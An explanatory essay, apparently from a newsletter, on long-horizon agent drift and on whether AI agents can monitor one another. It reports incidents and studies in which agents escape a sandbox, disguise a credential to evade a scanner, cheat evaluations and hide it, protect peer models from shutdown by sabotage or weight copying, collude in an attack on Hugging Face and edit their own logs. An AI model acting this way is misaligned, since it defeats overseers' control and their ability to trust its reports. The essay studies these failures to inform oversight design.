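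## Whether an agent's self-monitoring holds over long tasks

A single patch takes an agent a few minutes. Suppose the engineer now gives the billing agent a weekend-long task, moving every customer to a new payment provider. She tells it not to change live customer records until she has approved the changes. The agent may take hundreds of steps before she looks again, and it has to follow that rule at every step.

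The agent could break the rule through error, for example by mistaking the live database for the test copy, which is as likely on Friday evening as on Sunday. It could also drift, gradually departing from its original instructions, so that a breach becomes more likely as the task goes on. Or it could deliberately conceal a breach, knowingly making a forbidden change and leaving it out of the report. More skill should reduce errors and reminders should reduce drift, but neither does much to prevent deliberate concealment.

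### How small risks add up

An agent is more likely to break a rule during a longer task even if its self-monitoring never gets worse. If it follows the rule with probability 0.995 at each step, regardless of what happened earlier, it completes *n* steps without a breach with probability 0.995ⁿ. That is about 0.90 for 20 steps and 0.37 for 200. To complete 90% of 200-step tasks without a breach, it would have to follow the rule with probability of about 0.9995 at each step, which allows about one breach in 1,900 steps.

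This calculation treats the steps as independent, so it can overstate or understate the risk. Suppose the agent understands the rule in 95% of its runs and never breaks it, but misreads it in the other 5% and breaks it at one step in ten. Average compliance per step is still 0.995, yet about 95% of 200-step tasks have no breach. If instead the agent loses track of the rule halfway through and the chance of a breach rises from 0.5% to 2% a step, only about 8% of the tasks have no breach. Trials on 20-step tasks would not reveal that rise.

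### Rules that fade or disappear

One explanation for drift is that early instructions have less influence as the context fills. By Sunday, the engineer's single sentence shares the context with hundreds of pages of code, test results and notes. Models tend to become less accurate as their context grows, even when it still contains everything they need. *Slipstream* (2026), a paper on managing long contexts, cites reported accuracy losses of 13.9% to 85%. *Governance Decay* (2026) cites a study by Gamage in which models became less likely to follow rules about what to leave out or avoid as conversations grew longer. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), the company's models were worse at remembering instructions on long runs, and training them to remember kept them aligned for longer.

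A rule can also disappear from the context altogether. Every model has a limit on how much text it can take in at once. When an agent nears that limit, the software around it usually has a model summarise the work so far, deletes the history and lets the agent continue from the summary. Developers call this compaction. If the summary omits the engineer's rule, the agent carries on without it.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) showed this with an email inbox in *Lost in Context Compaction*. They asked an agent running on gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, to suggest emails to delete, but not to delete any until told to. The agent followed that rule in all 100 sessions before compaction. After compaction, the researchers sent a message such as "continue", and the agent deleted emails without permission in 30 sessions. It broke the rule in 28 of the 75 sessions where the summary had dropped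 it (37%), and in 2 of the 25 where the summary had kept it (8%).

Repeating the rule after compaction reduced the number of sessions with deletions from 30 to 13. Some deletions may have remained partly because summaries can also change the task. In one session, the summary turned a request for suggestions into a task to delete promotional emails and spam.

Wang and colleagues found that only 17% of such rules survived on average across a range of summarising methods and settings. That average includes two simple methods that preserved none, and much of the test material was unrelated conversations joined together, so an early rule may have looked out of date. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, found much better retention in 44 real coding sessions, where 81% of users' instructions survived the next summary. Summaries dropped 6%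 of the instructions about what to build, but 36% of those about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone, which is the kind of rule the engineer gave about live records.

Salle and colleagues also had agents rebuild existing programs under three rules, which barred them from copying the original, using the internet or basing their version on the original. On average, the first summary omitted about one rule and the tenth omitted about two, although the prompt for each summary explicitly called for constraints. The OpenAI models omitted more rules and compacted very often, so part of that rise may come from their producing a larger share of the later summaries. GPT-5.3-Codex omitted an average of 2.73 of the three rules per summary, while Claude Opus 4.6 omitted 0.51.

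The researchers suspect that a model writing a summary focuses on what it needs to continue the task, which doesn't include the rules. More frequent compaction barely affected the scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, probably because they could reread their own files. A company that measures only finished work would therefore not notice that the rules were missing from the summary.

This kind of drift has a fairly simple remedy. When Wang and colleagues stored the rules separately and added them back after each summary, over 90% of the rules survived. For the most important rules, a company can avoid relying on the agent's memory by withholding permission to write to the live database until the engineer grants it.

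### Following its own precedents

A language model tends to continue the pattern of the text in its context, and on a long task much of that text shows what the agent has already done. Suppose the agent edits a live record to fix an obvious mistake. Its context now contains an example of an agent that edits live records, and another edit would fit the pattern.

*Technical Report* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025) studied drift in a simulated investment fund. The system prompt, which holds an agent's standing instructions, set a goal such as reducing the emissions of the companies in the portfolio. At each step the agent traded shares for one quarter. It also received emails and news articles with arguments for pursuing profit, but none contained an order to change its goal. No group of shares served both goals, so the researchers could measure drift by how the agent allocated its money.

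The experiment covered four models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o mini. All four moved substantial sums towards the competing goal within 30 steps when they were merely told their goal, but they hardly drifted when told it was their only goal. In a harder version, the agents had to pursue profit temporarily and then return to cutting emissions. GPT-4o mini drifted considerably after 16 steps of pursuing profit, whereas Claude 3.5 Sonnet returned to its original goal almost completely even after 64 steps and more than 90,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). The agents failed to sell the old shares more often than they bought the wrong new ones.

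To look for the cause of the drift, Arike and colleagues replaced the profit-seeking phase of the agent's history with one equally long message that repeated a single token. Most of the drift disappeared, so distance from the instructions explained little of it. Then they kept the user's messages but replaced the agent's replies with random text. Drift increased with the number of random replies, which suggests that agents copy what they appear to have been doing. However, most of the correlations were not statistically significant, and the researchers call this evidence only suggestive.

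In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) ran similar simulations with newer models. They also tested what happens when a model takes over a task from an agent that has already drifted.

| Situation | Kept or recovered the goal | Drifted |
|---|---|---|
| 30 steps of emails and news against the goal | All the newer models | GPT-4o mini |
| Takeover after GPT-4o mini had drifted for 30 steps | GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini | Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash adopted the drift; the reasoning versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 only partly recovered |
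| Takeover from GPT-4o mini 10 steps after a 32-step temporary goal ended | Only GPT-5.1 consistently | Most of the others |
| Goal reversed after 15 steps of the agent's own work | The GPT and Gemini models, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning | Qwen3-235B, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning |

The newer models resisted arguments well but often followed precedent. If a company replaces its model halfway through a job, the new model may therefore continue the old one's bad behavior. The test with the reversed goal is closest to self-monitoring because each agent continued from its own history. But the researchers changed the system prompt without announcing it, and overlooking such a change is different from gradually abandoning instructions.

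These experiments are small, with at most ten runs of each set-up, and developers have since replaced most of the models. The results also depend on the setting. In a simulated emergency department, nearly all the newer models returned to their instructions after taking over from a drifting agent. Those instructions were to put insured patients first, while messages and patients' deaths gave the models reasons to treat the sickest first. Because drift is measured against the instructions, which may be bad, an agent that kept insured patients ahead of sicker ones counted as not drifting.

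*Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026) reports that three models readily abandoned instructions that conflicted with security or privacy, but resisted pressure to make code less secure or less private. Violations tended to increase over time, especially under pressure, so a company can't assume that an agent that follows a rule in the first hour will still follow it in the tenth.

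### Pressure to finish

Instructions can often be read in several ways, only some of which let the agent finish its task. With 4,000 records still to move, the billing agent might decide that the engineer's Friday approval of a test batch also covered the rest. Training that rewards finished tasks would make an agent more likely to choose such a reading. The evidence for this effect comes mostly from incidents, where it is hard to isolate a cause.

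OpenAI describes a case involving an internal model designed to work alone for very long periods. The company tested it on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and told it to post its results only to Slack, a workplace messaging service. The model instead followed the contest's instructions, which call for a pull request on the public code-sharing site GitHub. It was running in a sandbox, a closed environment meant to keep it from reaching outside. Earlier models had given up at that point, but this one spent an hour finding a weakness in the sandbox and then published its result.

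OpenAI doesn't say whether the model lost track of the instruction about Slack or gave the contest's rules priority, so the incident could be drift or a bad choice between conflicting instructions. The model was hardly trying to hide the result, which it published under a pull request that anyone could read.

In another case, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions from the server that scored the task. A security scanner blocked it after detecting a login credential in its code. To hide the credential from the scanner, the model split it into two disguised pieces and put them back together when the program ran. It told the user what it was doing.

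Forgetting the rules can't explain all such conduct. In Salle and colleagues' experiments, agents began cheating before the first compaction, while the rules were still in the context. The researchers suggest that cheating may even cause agents to lose the rules, since an agent in the middle of a forbidden action has little incentive to restate the rule in its summary.

OpenAI suspended internal access to the model, trained it to remember instructions better and added a monitor that can pause a session and alert the user. When the company replayed a small set of earlier cases, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misconduct, and the company judged everything they missed to be minor. It also reported no serious evasion in the several weeks after it restored access. These assessments are OpenAI's own and cover limited internal use, and the company did not publish rates. Smyth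 and colleagues note that, in a separate evaluation, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated worked together to hack the AI company Hugging Face.

### When the standard moves with the conduct

An agent can catch its own drift only if it still judges its work by the original instructions. If a summary omits the rule about live records, the agent will compare its changes with the summary and find nothing wrong. If an earlier edit set a precedent, that edit is still in the context when the agent checks the next one. Self-attribution bias can make the agent too lenient even when the rule is still in its context.

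Arike and colleagues asked each agent at the end of a run what its goal was. The models that had drifted furthest were the most likely to name the wrong goal. GPT-4o mini did so in a large majority of runs in the hardest setting, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet never did. If the engineer asks a drifting agent whether it is still following her instructions, it may say yes and be mistaken about what those instructions were.

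An agent's standard doesn't always change, however. In Menon and colleagues' takeover tests, some reasoning models identified the right goal but did not fully act on it. They typically invested new money correctly but kept shares that the previous agent should have sold. Such an agent still has the information it needs to notice the problem, and asking it directly about its existing holdings might be enough to make it correct the mistake.

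A separate monitor's standard doesn't shift in this way if it receives the engineer's original instructions rather than the agent's later summary of them. The monitor also has to see enough of the work, because a reviewer who saw only one of the steps that hid the credential might have found it harmless. OpenAI's monitor follows the whole run for this reason. Following a long run makes it harder to keep the agent's own reasoning from the monitor than when a new session reviews a single patch.

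### Reports of success

Drift and error would do less harm if agents disclosed them in their final reports. But agents often report failed or forbidden work as success, which can affect even measurements of what they can do.

METR, an organisation that tests AI models, estimates a model's "50% time horizon", which is the length of task that the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a person. It uses more than 100 coding tasks, which take people between a few minutes and a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. Sol sometimes hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the secret tests, and in one task it extracted hidden source code that contained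 the expected answer. The estimate depended heavily on how METR scored these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. Leaving out the cheating removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, so it was not a neutral choice. A manager who accepts that "all tests pass" without finding out how they passed is in effect relying on the figure in the last row of the table.

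An agent can cheat without making a false report, but METR also observed Sol concealing misbehaviour. Incidents that OpenAI shared with METR included attempts to get another copy of the model to hide evidence. These attempts are much better evidence of deliberate concealment than a mistaken closing message would be. METR found it somewhat reassuring that such conduct was obvious enough to detect, and said it might worry more if future models appeared to behave better, because they might have learned to evade monitoring. OpenAI had the right to review METR's post before publication. METR says the review did not change its conclusions, but warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

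Smyth and colleagues also cite METR, which found more cheating on its hardest agent tasks and cases in which agents invented or misrepresented accomplishments. If harder tasks make agents more likely to cheat, their reports may be least reliable on the work that is hardest for others to check.

Better models don't necessarily admit more of their failures. *CURA* (2026), a paper on alarms for agents that operate computers, compares two agents on the same 361 tasks. The stronger one, qwen3.7-plus, solved 290 tasks, and 80.7% of its 331 claims of success were correct. The weaker one, UI-TARS-1.5-7B, solved 113, and only 44.9% of its claims of success were correct. But the weaker agent declared failure 142 times, while the stronger one never did. The stronger agent reported success on 64 of the 71 tasks it failed (90%), compared with 118 of 248 (48%) for the weaker one.

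Even current models differ widely in how often they admit that their work is incomplete. In Smyth and colleagues' file reviews, Claude Opus 5 admitted this in 25 of the 61 reviews it left incomplete, and GPT-5.6 Sol in 3 of 59. The researchers did not try to infer intent, so these figures do not distinguish carelessness from concealment.

Many false reports look like plain error. In one session that Yang and colleagues examined, an agent merged changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result and said it was done. But it had uploaded the changes to the wrong place, so they were missing from the pull request the user cared about. Nothing suggests drift or an intention to deceive. The agent had treated the passed tests as proof that the work was done, although they did not test whether the changes had reached the pull request. Checking the pull request would have exposed the mistake.

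### Recovery and its limits

Agents complete longer tasks than they used to. Menon and colleagues cite research by Kwa and others that found the 50% time horizon doubling about every seven months from 2019. METR estimated it at 2 hours 42 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an earlier OpenAI coding model. GPT-5.6 Sol's 11.3 hours is about four times as long, even when every detected cheating attempt is counted as a failure. The uncertainty ranges of the two estimates overlap slightly.

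That growth would be hard to explain if every slip ruined a task. Agents can run a test, see it fail and repair the code. Suppose an agent makes a slip that could ruin the task at one step in 200. If it repairs nine out of ten of these slips in time, its chance of getting through 200 steps rises from 0.37 to about 0.90. Some agents also cope well with lost context. Salle and colleagues found that GPT-5.4's scores did not fall even after 16 or more compactions, though those of the older GPT-5.3-Codex did.

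But time horizons and benchmark scores mainly measure whether agents finish their tasks. An agent can replace a bad patch with a better one, but it may not be able to undo the effects of breaching an instruction. OpenAI quickly closed the pull request that its model had opened against instructions, but other contestants had already seen the method, and six later record-setting entries cite it. If the billing agent changes live records on Saturday, it may notice and restore them on Sunday, but some customers may already have been charged by then.

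## Whether agents can police one another

A second agent that still has the engineer's instructions might notice when the first agent breaks a rule it has lost, or catch a misunderstanding that the first would miss when reviewing its own work. A second agent costs little more to run than a self-check and is available all weekend. Its value depends on whether it notices what the first agent missed and then objects.

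### What a second checker adds

Suppose the billing agent's self-check misses 40% of bad patches, as in the earlier example, and a second agent reviewing the same patches misses 20%. A bad patch reaches customers only if both miss it. If the misses are independent, 8% of bad patches (0.4 × 0.2) reach customers.

The misses are seldom independent. Let *q*₁ and *q*₂ be the two miss rates and ρ the correlation between the misses, which is 0 if knowing that one checker missed a patch tells you nothing about the other. The share of bad patches that both miss is

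*q*₁*q*₂ + ρ√(*q*₁(1 − *q*₁) × *q*₂(1 − *q*₂))

The square root is the product of the two standard deviations, since a yes-or-no outcome with probability *q* has a standard deviation of √(*q*(1 − *q*)). Here the product is about 0.196. With a correlation of 0.5, the two checkers together miss 0.08 + 0.5 × 0.196, or about 18%.

Of every 100 bad patches, the self-check lets 40 through. An independent reviewer with a 20% miss rate would catch 32 of those, but the second agent, which has the same overall miss rate, catches about 22. It still more than halves the number of bad patches that get through. A company that already uses the second agent gains very little from adding the self-check, which reduces the misses from 20 to 18.

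A correlation this high can arise because some faults are harder to see than others, even without collusion or similar training. Suppose 60 of the 100 bad patches contain slips and 40 rest on a misunderstanding of how the company charges its customers. The self-check finds all of the slips but none of the misunderstandings. If the reviewer misses two of the slips and 18 of the misunderstandings, its overall miss rate is 20%, and 18 bad patches get past both checkers. Two human reviewers would probably miss some of the same faults for the same reason.

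A reviewer with a worse overall record can therefore be the better second checker. Suppose another agent misses 46 of the slips but only four of the misunderstandings. It misses half of all bad patches, but only four get past both it and the self-check.

A company can measure the overlap directly, without estimating ρ, by giving both checkers the same 200 patches that it knows are bad and counting how many both miss. If both miss 36, or 18%, the margin of error is about five percentage points either way, which is small enough to rule out the 8% that independence would predict. Ideally the patches would contain mistakes that agents made in ordinary work.

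### How often models make the same mistakes

Models from different companies often give the same wrong answers. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time on average, compared with a third if they had chosen at random. In a second dataset, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the figure was 42%, against 13% by chance.

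Pairs of models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often than other pairs, but on the first collection the difference was only about two percentage points after adjusting for accuracy. Accuracy mattered more. The more accurate two models were, the more often they made the same mistake, even if they came from different companies. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public connection between them.

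UT Austin advises having one developer's model review another's work. This helps less when both models make the same mistakes, and the good models a company would want as reviewers overlap the most in their mistakes. The advice may still be worth following, since the review costs little and even a small reduction in overlap is useful, but using a different developer's model does not guarantee an independent review.

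Kim and colleagues' 60% can't stand in for ρ in the formula, because it measures how often two wrong models choose the same wrong answer, and the formula needs to know how often they are wrong on the same question. A measure called error consistency comes closer:

*k* = (*c*ₒ − *c*ₑ) ÷ (1 − *c*ₑ)

Here *c*ₒ is the share of questions on which two models are both right or both wrong, and *c*ₑ is the share expected by chance given their accuracies. Two models that are each right 90% of the time would match on 0.9² + 0.1², or 82%, of questions by chance. If they match on 91%, *k* is 0.5, and each model shares 55% of its errors with the other instead of the 10% expected by chance.

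In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) refined this measure to count two different wrong answers as disagreement and to account for how strongly each model favours each option. They found that as leading models became more capable, their mistakes became more alike.

They also tested whether reviewers favor models similar to themselves. Nine models judged other models' written answers to difficult exam questions, without seeing the correct answers. Every judge gave higher marks to models whose answers resembled its own. Part of this preference is justified, because a good judge will resemble other good models, but the effect remained after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B judged 71% of the answers from a small model in its own family to be correct, and 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B. On multiple-choice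 versions of the questions, the small model scored 41% and the Llama model 51%.

Kim and colleagues explain that a model judging another marks a wrong answer correct when it would give the same answer itself, so it overrates models weaker than itself. It also underrates stronger models, because it marks them down on questions where they are right and it is wrong. A company that has a small, cheap model review a much better one can therefore expect it to mistakenly reject some good patches.

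Both studies used models that are now well out of date, but a recent measurement is consistent with their findings. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models failed a question about Colombian law, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models answered 84.3% of the questions correctly, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. Voting would have worked far better if the models' errors had been independent. Fifteen independent voters who were each right only 70% of the time would produce a correct majority about 95% of the time.

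At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but nothing in the votes identified the correct answer. Disagreement could still be useful to a company that sends every patch its reviewers disagree on to an engineer. A bad patch would then get past the reviewers only if all of them approved it. However, the engineer would have to read a great many patches, since with 15 reviewers at least one will often wrongly reject a good patch.

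The three studies tested what models know or believe, whereas reviewing code can also involve running it. Two agents may share a wrong idea of how the payment provider handles refunds, but if either replays last month's charges through the patched software, the result will show that both are wrong. An agent that chooses and runs its own tests is therefore likely to be more independent than one that only reads the patch, though none of the studies measured this.

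### A manager with the shopkeeper's weaknesses

Firms also try to make a checker independent by giving it a different job. A manager who is responsible for profits has reason to refuse a discount that a friendly shop assistant would grant. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) tried this arrangement with agents in a small shop that the company set up in its offices with Andon Labs.

In the first phase, an agent called Claudius ran the shop alone and lost money, partly because staff talked it into discounts and free goods. For the second phase, the company upgraded the model, gave Claudius better tools and added a manager called Seymour Cash, which ran on the same model as Claudius. The manager set sales targets, received reports from Claudius and announced that all financial decisions needed its approval.

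Discounts fell by about 80% after the manager arrived, and the number of items given away halved. The manager turned down more than a hundred requests to treat customers leniently but approved about eight times as many. The number of refunds tripled and store credits doubled under its management, and in both cases the shop gave up the revenue entirely. Some of those approvals may have been reasonable, and Anthropic doesn't give the sums involved. Still, the company thinks the shop may have started to make money in spite of its manager.

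The manager and the shopkeeper also missed the same legal problem. An employee asked whether the shop would agree in advance to a fixed price for January's onions, and the manager enthusiastically proposed terms for 400 pounds. Another employee had to tell the two agents about the Onion Futures Act, a 1958 American law that bans such contracts. When left alone at night, the agents sometimes spent hours congratulating each other about "eternal transcendence".

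Anthropic attributes the manager's poor performance to its sharing many of Claudius's blind spots, as expected when both are the same model. It also suspects that training models to be helpful made them act like a friend who wants to be nice. Giving a model the title of manager changes neither of these things. The manager's instructions called for discipline and its messages mentioned it repeatedly, but it usually granted requests for leniency.

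Two other changes worked better. Anthropic told Claudius to look up prices and delivery times before making an offer. Claudius then took longer to make offers and set higher prices, but its offers were more realistic. The company also gave the job of making T-shirts and other branded goods to a separate agent, so Claudius could concentrate on food and drink. This divided the work but did not give either agent the task of checking the other.

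Project Vend was an informal trial in which many things changed at once, including the customers, who gradually tired of trying to trick the shopkeeper. It therefore can't show how much the manager contributed, or whether a different model would have managed better. But some of the manager's work needed no judgement. One of its rules was that nothing should sell at a margin below 50%, and a till could enforce that rule without exception by rejecting lower prices.

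### Models that protect other models

Claudius's manager may have been lenient simply because it found the requests reasonable. A monitor might also notice a fault and cover it up. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, by researchers at UC Berkeley and UC Santa Cruz, tested whether models would disobey their instructions in order to protect another model from being shut down.

The researchers told each model about its past dealings with another model, its peer, and then gave it a task that conflicted with the peer's survival. They never asked it to protect the peer. Every model they tested protected its peer at least some of the time, including GPT 5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.1. Some deliberately put errors into their answers or changed system settings to disable a shutdown. Others pretended to follow their instructions, or copied the peer's weights (the numbers that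 make up a trained model) to another location. Models protected even peers that they recognised as uncooperative, but they protected cooperative ones more, at rates that reached 99% but were typically lower.

Deliberate errors and pretended compliance would be especially harmful in a monitor. A company might test the monitor, judge it trustworthy, and then rely on reports that left out another agent's faults.

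The cause is uncertain. Fortune (2026) reports that the researchers suggest models may have picked up the pattern from human writing, in which people protect those they care about and sometimes strangers too. They also suggest that models may be generally reluctant to harm other agents. Either would be enough to make a monitor's report unreliable, so a company doesn't need to know which is right before taking precautions.

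In the tests, the peer's survival was at stake, unlike in ordinary code review. A reviewer that rejects a billing patch sends it back to its author to revise, and the study does not show that models would lie to spare another agent a rewrite. The study is more relevant if the company uses reviews to decide which agents to replace and the reviewing agent knows it. The simplest precaution is not to tell the reviewer who wrote the patch, how helpful that agent has been, or what will happen to it after a bad review. Employers can rarely arrange this among colleagues who share an office, but a company controls everything that enters a new agent's context.

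### What agents did when others broke the rules

In July 2026, OpenAI tested whether tens of thousands of agents could exploit specified weaknesses in software. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but about 1,200 found and used a shared message board that nobody had authorised. About 700 went on to take part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined the messages and about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' private reasoning. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt at Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. They found that many agents had tasks that were impossible to complete by the permitted method and were looking for another way to pass. Most joined the attack hoping to learn how the scoring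 program worked.

The incident is useful evidence on mutual policing because so many agents could see what the others were doing. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90% joined in, though some may have done so only briefly. In samples of 10 to 30 transcripts, the investigators found that agents often recognised that they or others were doing something unintended. They found no agent that had concluded that the attack was part of its task.

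Few agents objected, and those that did seldom went far:

| Response | What the investigators found |
|---|---|
| Refused to take part | One agent, which judged the activity malicious |
| Held back from some actions | One agent that would not delete or restart Hugging Face's machines but went on using stolen credentials, and some others that made minor changes |
| Stopped another agent | One veto, against emailing the owner of a dataset, which the other agent obeyed |
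| Considered alerting a person | Between three and six agents |
| Alerted a person | None |

The investigators came across the single refusal but didn't make a full count of refusals. Up to about 50 of the 533 agents didn't join. Some of those may also have refused, while others may have been busy with something else or have reached the end of their runs. The investigators did search all the transcripts for agents that considered alerting a person. AI agents did most of the reading, so all these figures could be somewhat off.

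You may learn little about an agent's general conduct from its objection to one act. In one case, an agent that had gained access to somebody's email account asked the board whether it could write to the owner of a private dataset. A second agent replied that this would be social engineering (manipulating a person to gain access) and forbade it. The investigators think the second agent was probably also taking part in the attack.

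The agents that considered alerting a person gave several reasons for not doing so. Some decided that it wasn't their task. Others saw no easy way to reach anyone and didn't look for one. Some treated the message board as the proper authority and took their concerns there instead. One agent that found an exposed private key asked the board to contain the problem urgently. A clear reporting channel, with an instruction to use it, might have produced some reports, but we can't tell from the incident how many.

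### Whose rules the agents enforced

The agents policed one another, but they enforced the group's rules, not OpenAI's. They developed conventions for putting a job on hold, vetoing a plan and naming an owner for shared work. When one owner stopped responding, another agent looked up how long its colleagues had waited in an earlier case, announced a countdown and took over only when no veto arrived. Some agents began signing messages cryptographically so that others could be sure who had sent them. The system often failed. One agent, for example, allowed about 40 seconds for objections to a risky plan before going ahead. Still, many agents took these rules seriously.

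The agents also pressured one another to help the group cheat. Some experiments were likely to ruin the task of whichever agent ran them, and other agents recruited volunteers and held them to their promises. One agent that hesitated was told that it had little left to lose and that the result would save hundreds of others. In its reasoning, it weighed its reluctance against fairness to the group, and it appears to have gone ahead.

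Hurwicz's circle of guards works only if watching one another makes the guards behave honestly. On the message board, the agents' watching of one another mostly supported a shared plan to deceive the scoring program. Seeing others take part also seems to have weakened individual agents' scruples. One agent acknowledged that the attack was outside the intended scope, then wrote: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

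The agents were also very similar. About 95% of those involved were copies of one internal research model, and nearly all the rest were GPT-5.6 Sol, from the same company. Copies of one model tend to reach the same conclusion about the same obstacle, so 500 agents joining the attack is much weaker evidence than 500 people independently making the same choice. For the same reason, adding more copies to the board would have added few independent chances of an objection. One OpenAI researcher also told the investigators that agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases, which may have made them more likely to accept assignments from one another.

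The incident also gives a monitor less reason to trust an agent's record. The agents had altered parts of about 7% of the transcripts that the investigators examined. All the alterations they found were small tests and easy to spot, and the agents' stated aim was to fool the scoring program, not people. The investigators could not rule out having missed subtler changes. These transcripts provide many examples of agents altering their own logs, which the newsletter posts on self-attestation had lacked. A second agent that judged the first by such a transcript could have been misled even if its judgement was sound and it had no wish to protect anyone.

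None of this shows how often agents in general would join an attack or fail to report one. The 1,200 agents on the board were a small fraction of those launched and not a random sample, because agents with impossible tasks were the most likely to look for a way to cheat and so find the board. The 533 had then spent hours among other agents that were trying to cheat. OpenAI set the period that the investigators could examine and agreed on the questions with them. Their remit didn't cover whether the conduct was part of a wider pattern, how it had arisen in training or how well OpenAI's safeguards worked. OpenAI could also remove confidential details from the report, though the investigators state that they noted any removal that was important to their conclusions.

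The agents on the board were also bystanders and accomplices, and none had the job of supervising the others. The incident is therefore evidence against relying on agents to report one another spontaneously, but much weaker evidence against appointing one as a monitor. A company that appoints a monitor can avoid most of what went wrong here by using a different model, giving it the principal's original instructions and a record that the working agents can't edit, and keeping it off any channel where they could recruit it. The company can also let the monitor contact a named person directly and pause the work until that person replies.

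## Where the comparison with employees breaks down

Second signatures, limited access and audits explain only part of an employee's good conduct. An engineer who merges an untested patch also knows she could lose her bonus, her job or her colleagues' respect. As far as anyone can tell, the billing agent has no such worries. For this reason Kolt, who applied the principal-agent problem to AI, doubts that the usual remedies carry over as easily as the problem does. Principals developed those remedies (incentives, monitoring and enforcement) for dealing with people.

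### Pay, promotion and punishment

An incentive ties what the agent wants to what the principal wants. A sales manager on commission earns more when the firm sells more, but an AI agent has no use for a commission. Kolt cites the legal scholars Mark Lemley and Bryan Casey, who point out that robots maximise whatever their programmers choose, which need not be money. Developers could perhaps build an agent that cares about its own funds. The philosopher Matthew Oliver, whom Kolt also cites, objects that such an agent's interests would conflict with its principal's, which is the problem agency law exists to deal with. For example, a billing agent that wanted to earn a fee for each repair would have a reason to put off fixing some faults until the following week.

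Kolt adds that incentives address disloyalty, whereas AI agents often fail through incompetence. A bonus would not help a customer-service agent that misstates company policy in an unfamiliar case. But incompetence doesn't explain everything agents have done wrong. METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol conceal misbehaviour, and many of the agents that attacked Hugging Face recognised that they were doing something unintended. Their training had probably left them with the wrong aims, which is closer to disloyalty, though a bonus wouldn't correct those aims either.

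Enforcement poses a similar problem. A principal can dismiss a human agent, the law can fine or imprison them, and other people can think less of them. But fines and prison deter only those who value money and freedom, and dismissing an AI agent can be expensive for a company that depends on it for important work. Kolt mentions in a note that Lawrence Solum, another legal scholar, saw a similar difficulty with corporations. Courts still fine corporations, and the fines have some effect because a company's owners and managers care about its money. A fine for an AI agent's misconduct could work in the same indirect way.

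### Identity, copies and speed

An engineer's reputation gives her a reason to behave well, since a bad reference could follow her for years. It also helps her next employer predict how she will work. An agent's reputation can at most help with prediction, and it soon goes out of date. "The billing agent" is a name for a model, instructions, some tools and perhaps a file of notes, any of which may change overnight. If the supplier replaces the model, two years of clean merges are the record of a different system. The World Economic Forum's rule that test results apply only to the configuration that produced them should therefore also cover track records.

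A hundred engineers have different habits, but a hundred agents are often copies of one model. Suppose that any engineer has a 2% chance of misunderstanding how the company charges for part of a month. If the engineers learned the rule separately, about two of them will have it wrong, and their colleagues may notice. If the model has the same 2% chance and every copy shares the misunderstanding, there is a 98% chance that none of the agents has it wrong and a 2% chance that all hundred do. The expected number is two in both cases, but when the copies are wrong, none of them can correct the others, so the company should try a new model on a few customers first. Uniformity also makes inspection easier, because such a fault found in one copy is probably in all of them.

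AI agents may also be able to start other agents, whereas an employee would have to hire somebody. Kolt notes that agency law normally allows an agent to appoint a subagent only if the principal consents or an emergency leaves no time to ask. He leaves open whether an AI subagent should report to the human principal or only to the agent that created it. Reporting to the principal seems clearly better for oversight, because otherwise the principal would learn about the subagent's work only from another agent, whose account may also be wrong.

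Speed affects how often somebody has to check an agent's work. Suppose an engineer merges five changes a day, an agent merges 200, and 1% of the changes are bad either way. In a five-day week, the engineer merges 25 changes, so a weekly audit would turn up a bad one about once a month. The agent merges 1,000, so about ten bad changes would go through between audits. To limit the agent to 25 changes between audits, the company would have to audit its work hourly during an eight-hour day, or cap the number of merges. Kolt expects monitoring at such speeds to be costly.

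### What is easier with an agent

No employer can record everything an engineer does, let alone what she thinks. As Kolt notes, designers can make an agent log all its actions automatically, and developers can read its intermediate reasoning, the text in which it works out what to do next. He cautions that this text may not show how the model reached its decision, and that it can run to thousands of words for a single action. People outside the leading AI companies see much less, because these companies don't release the training data for their best models.

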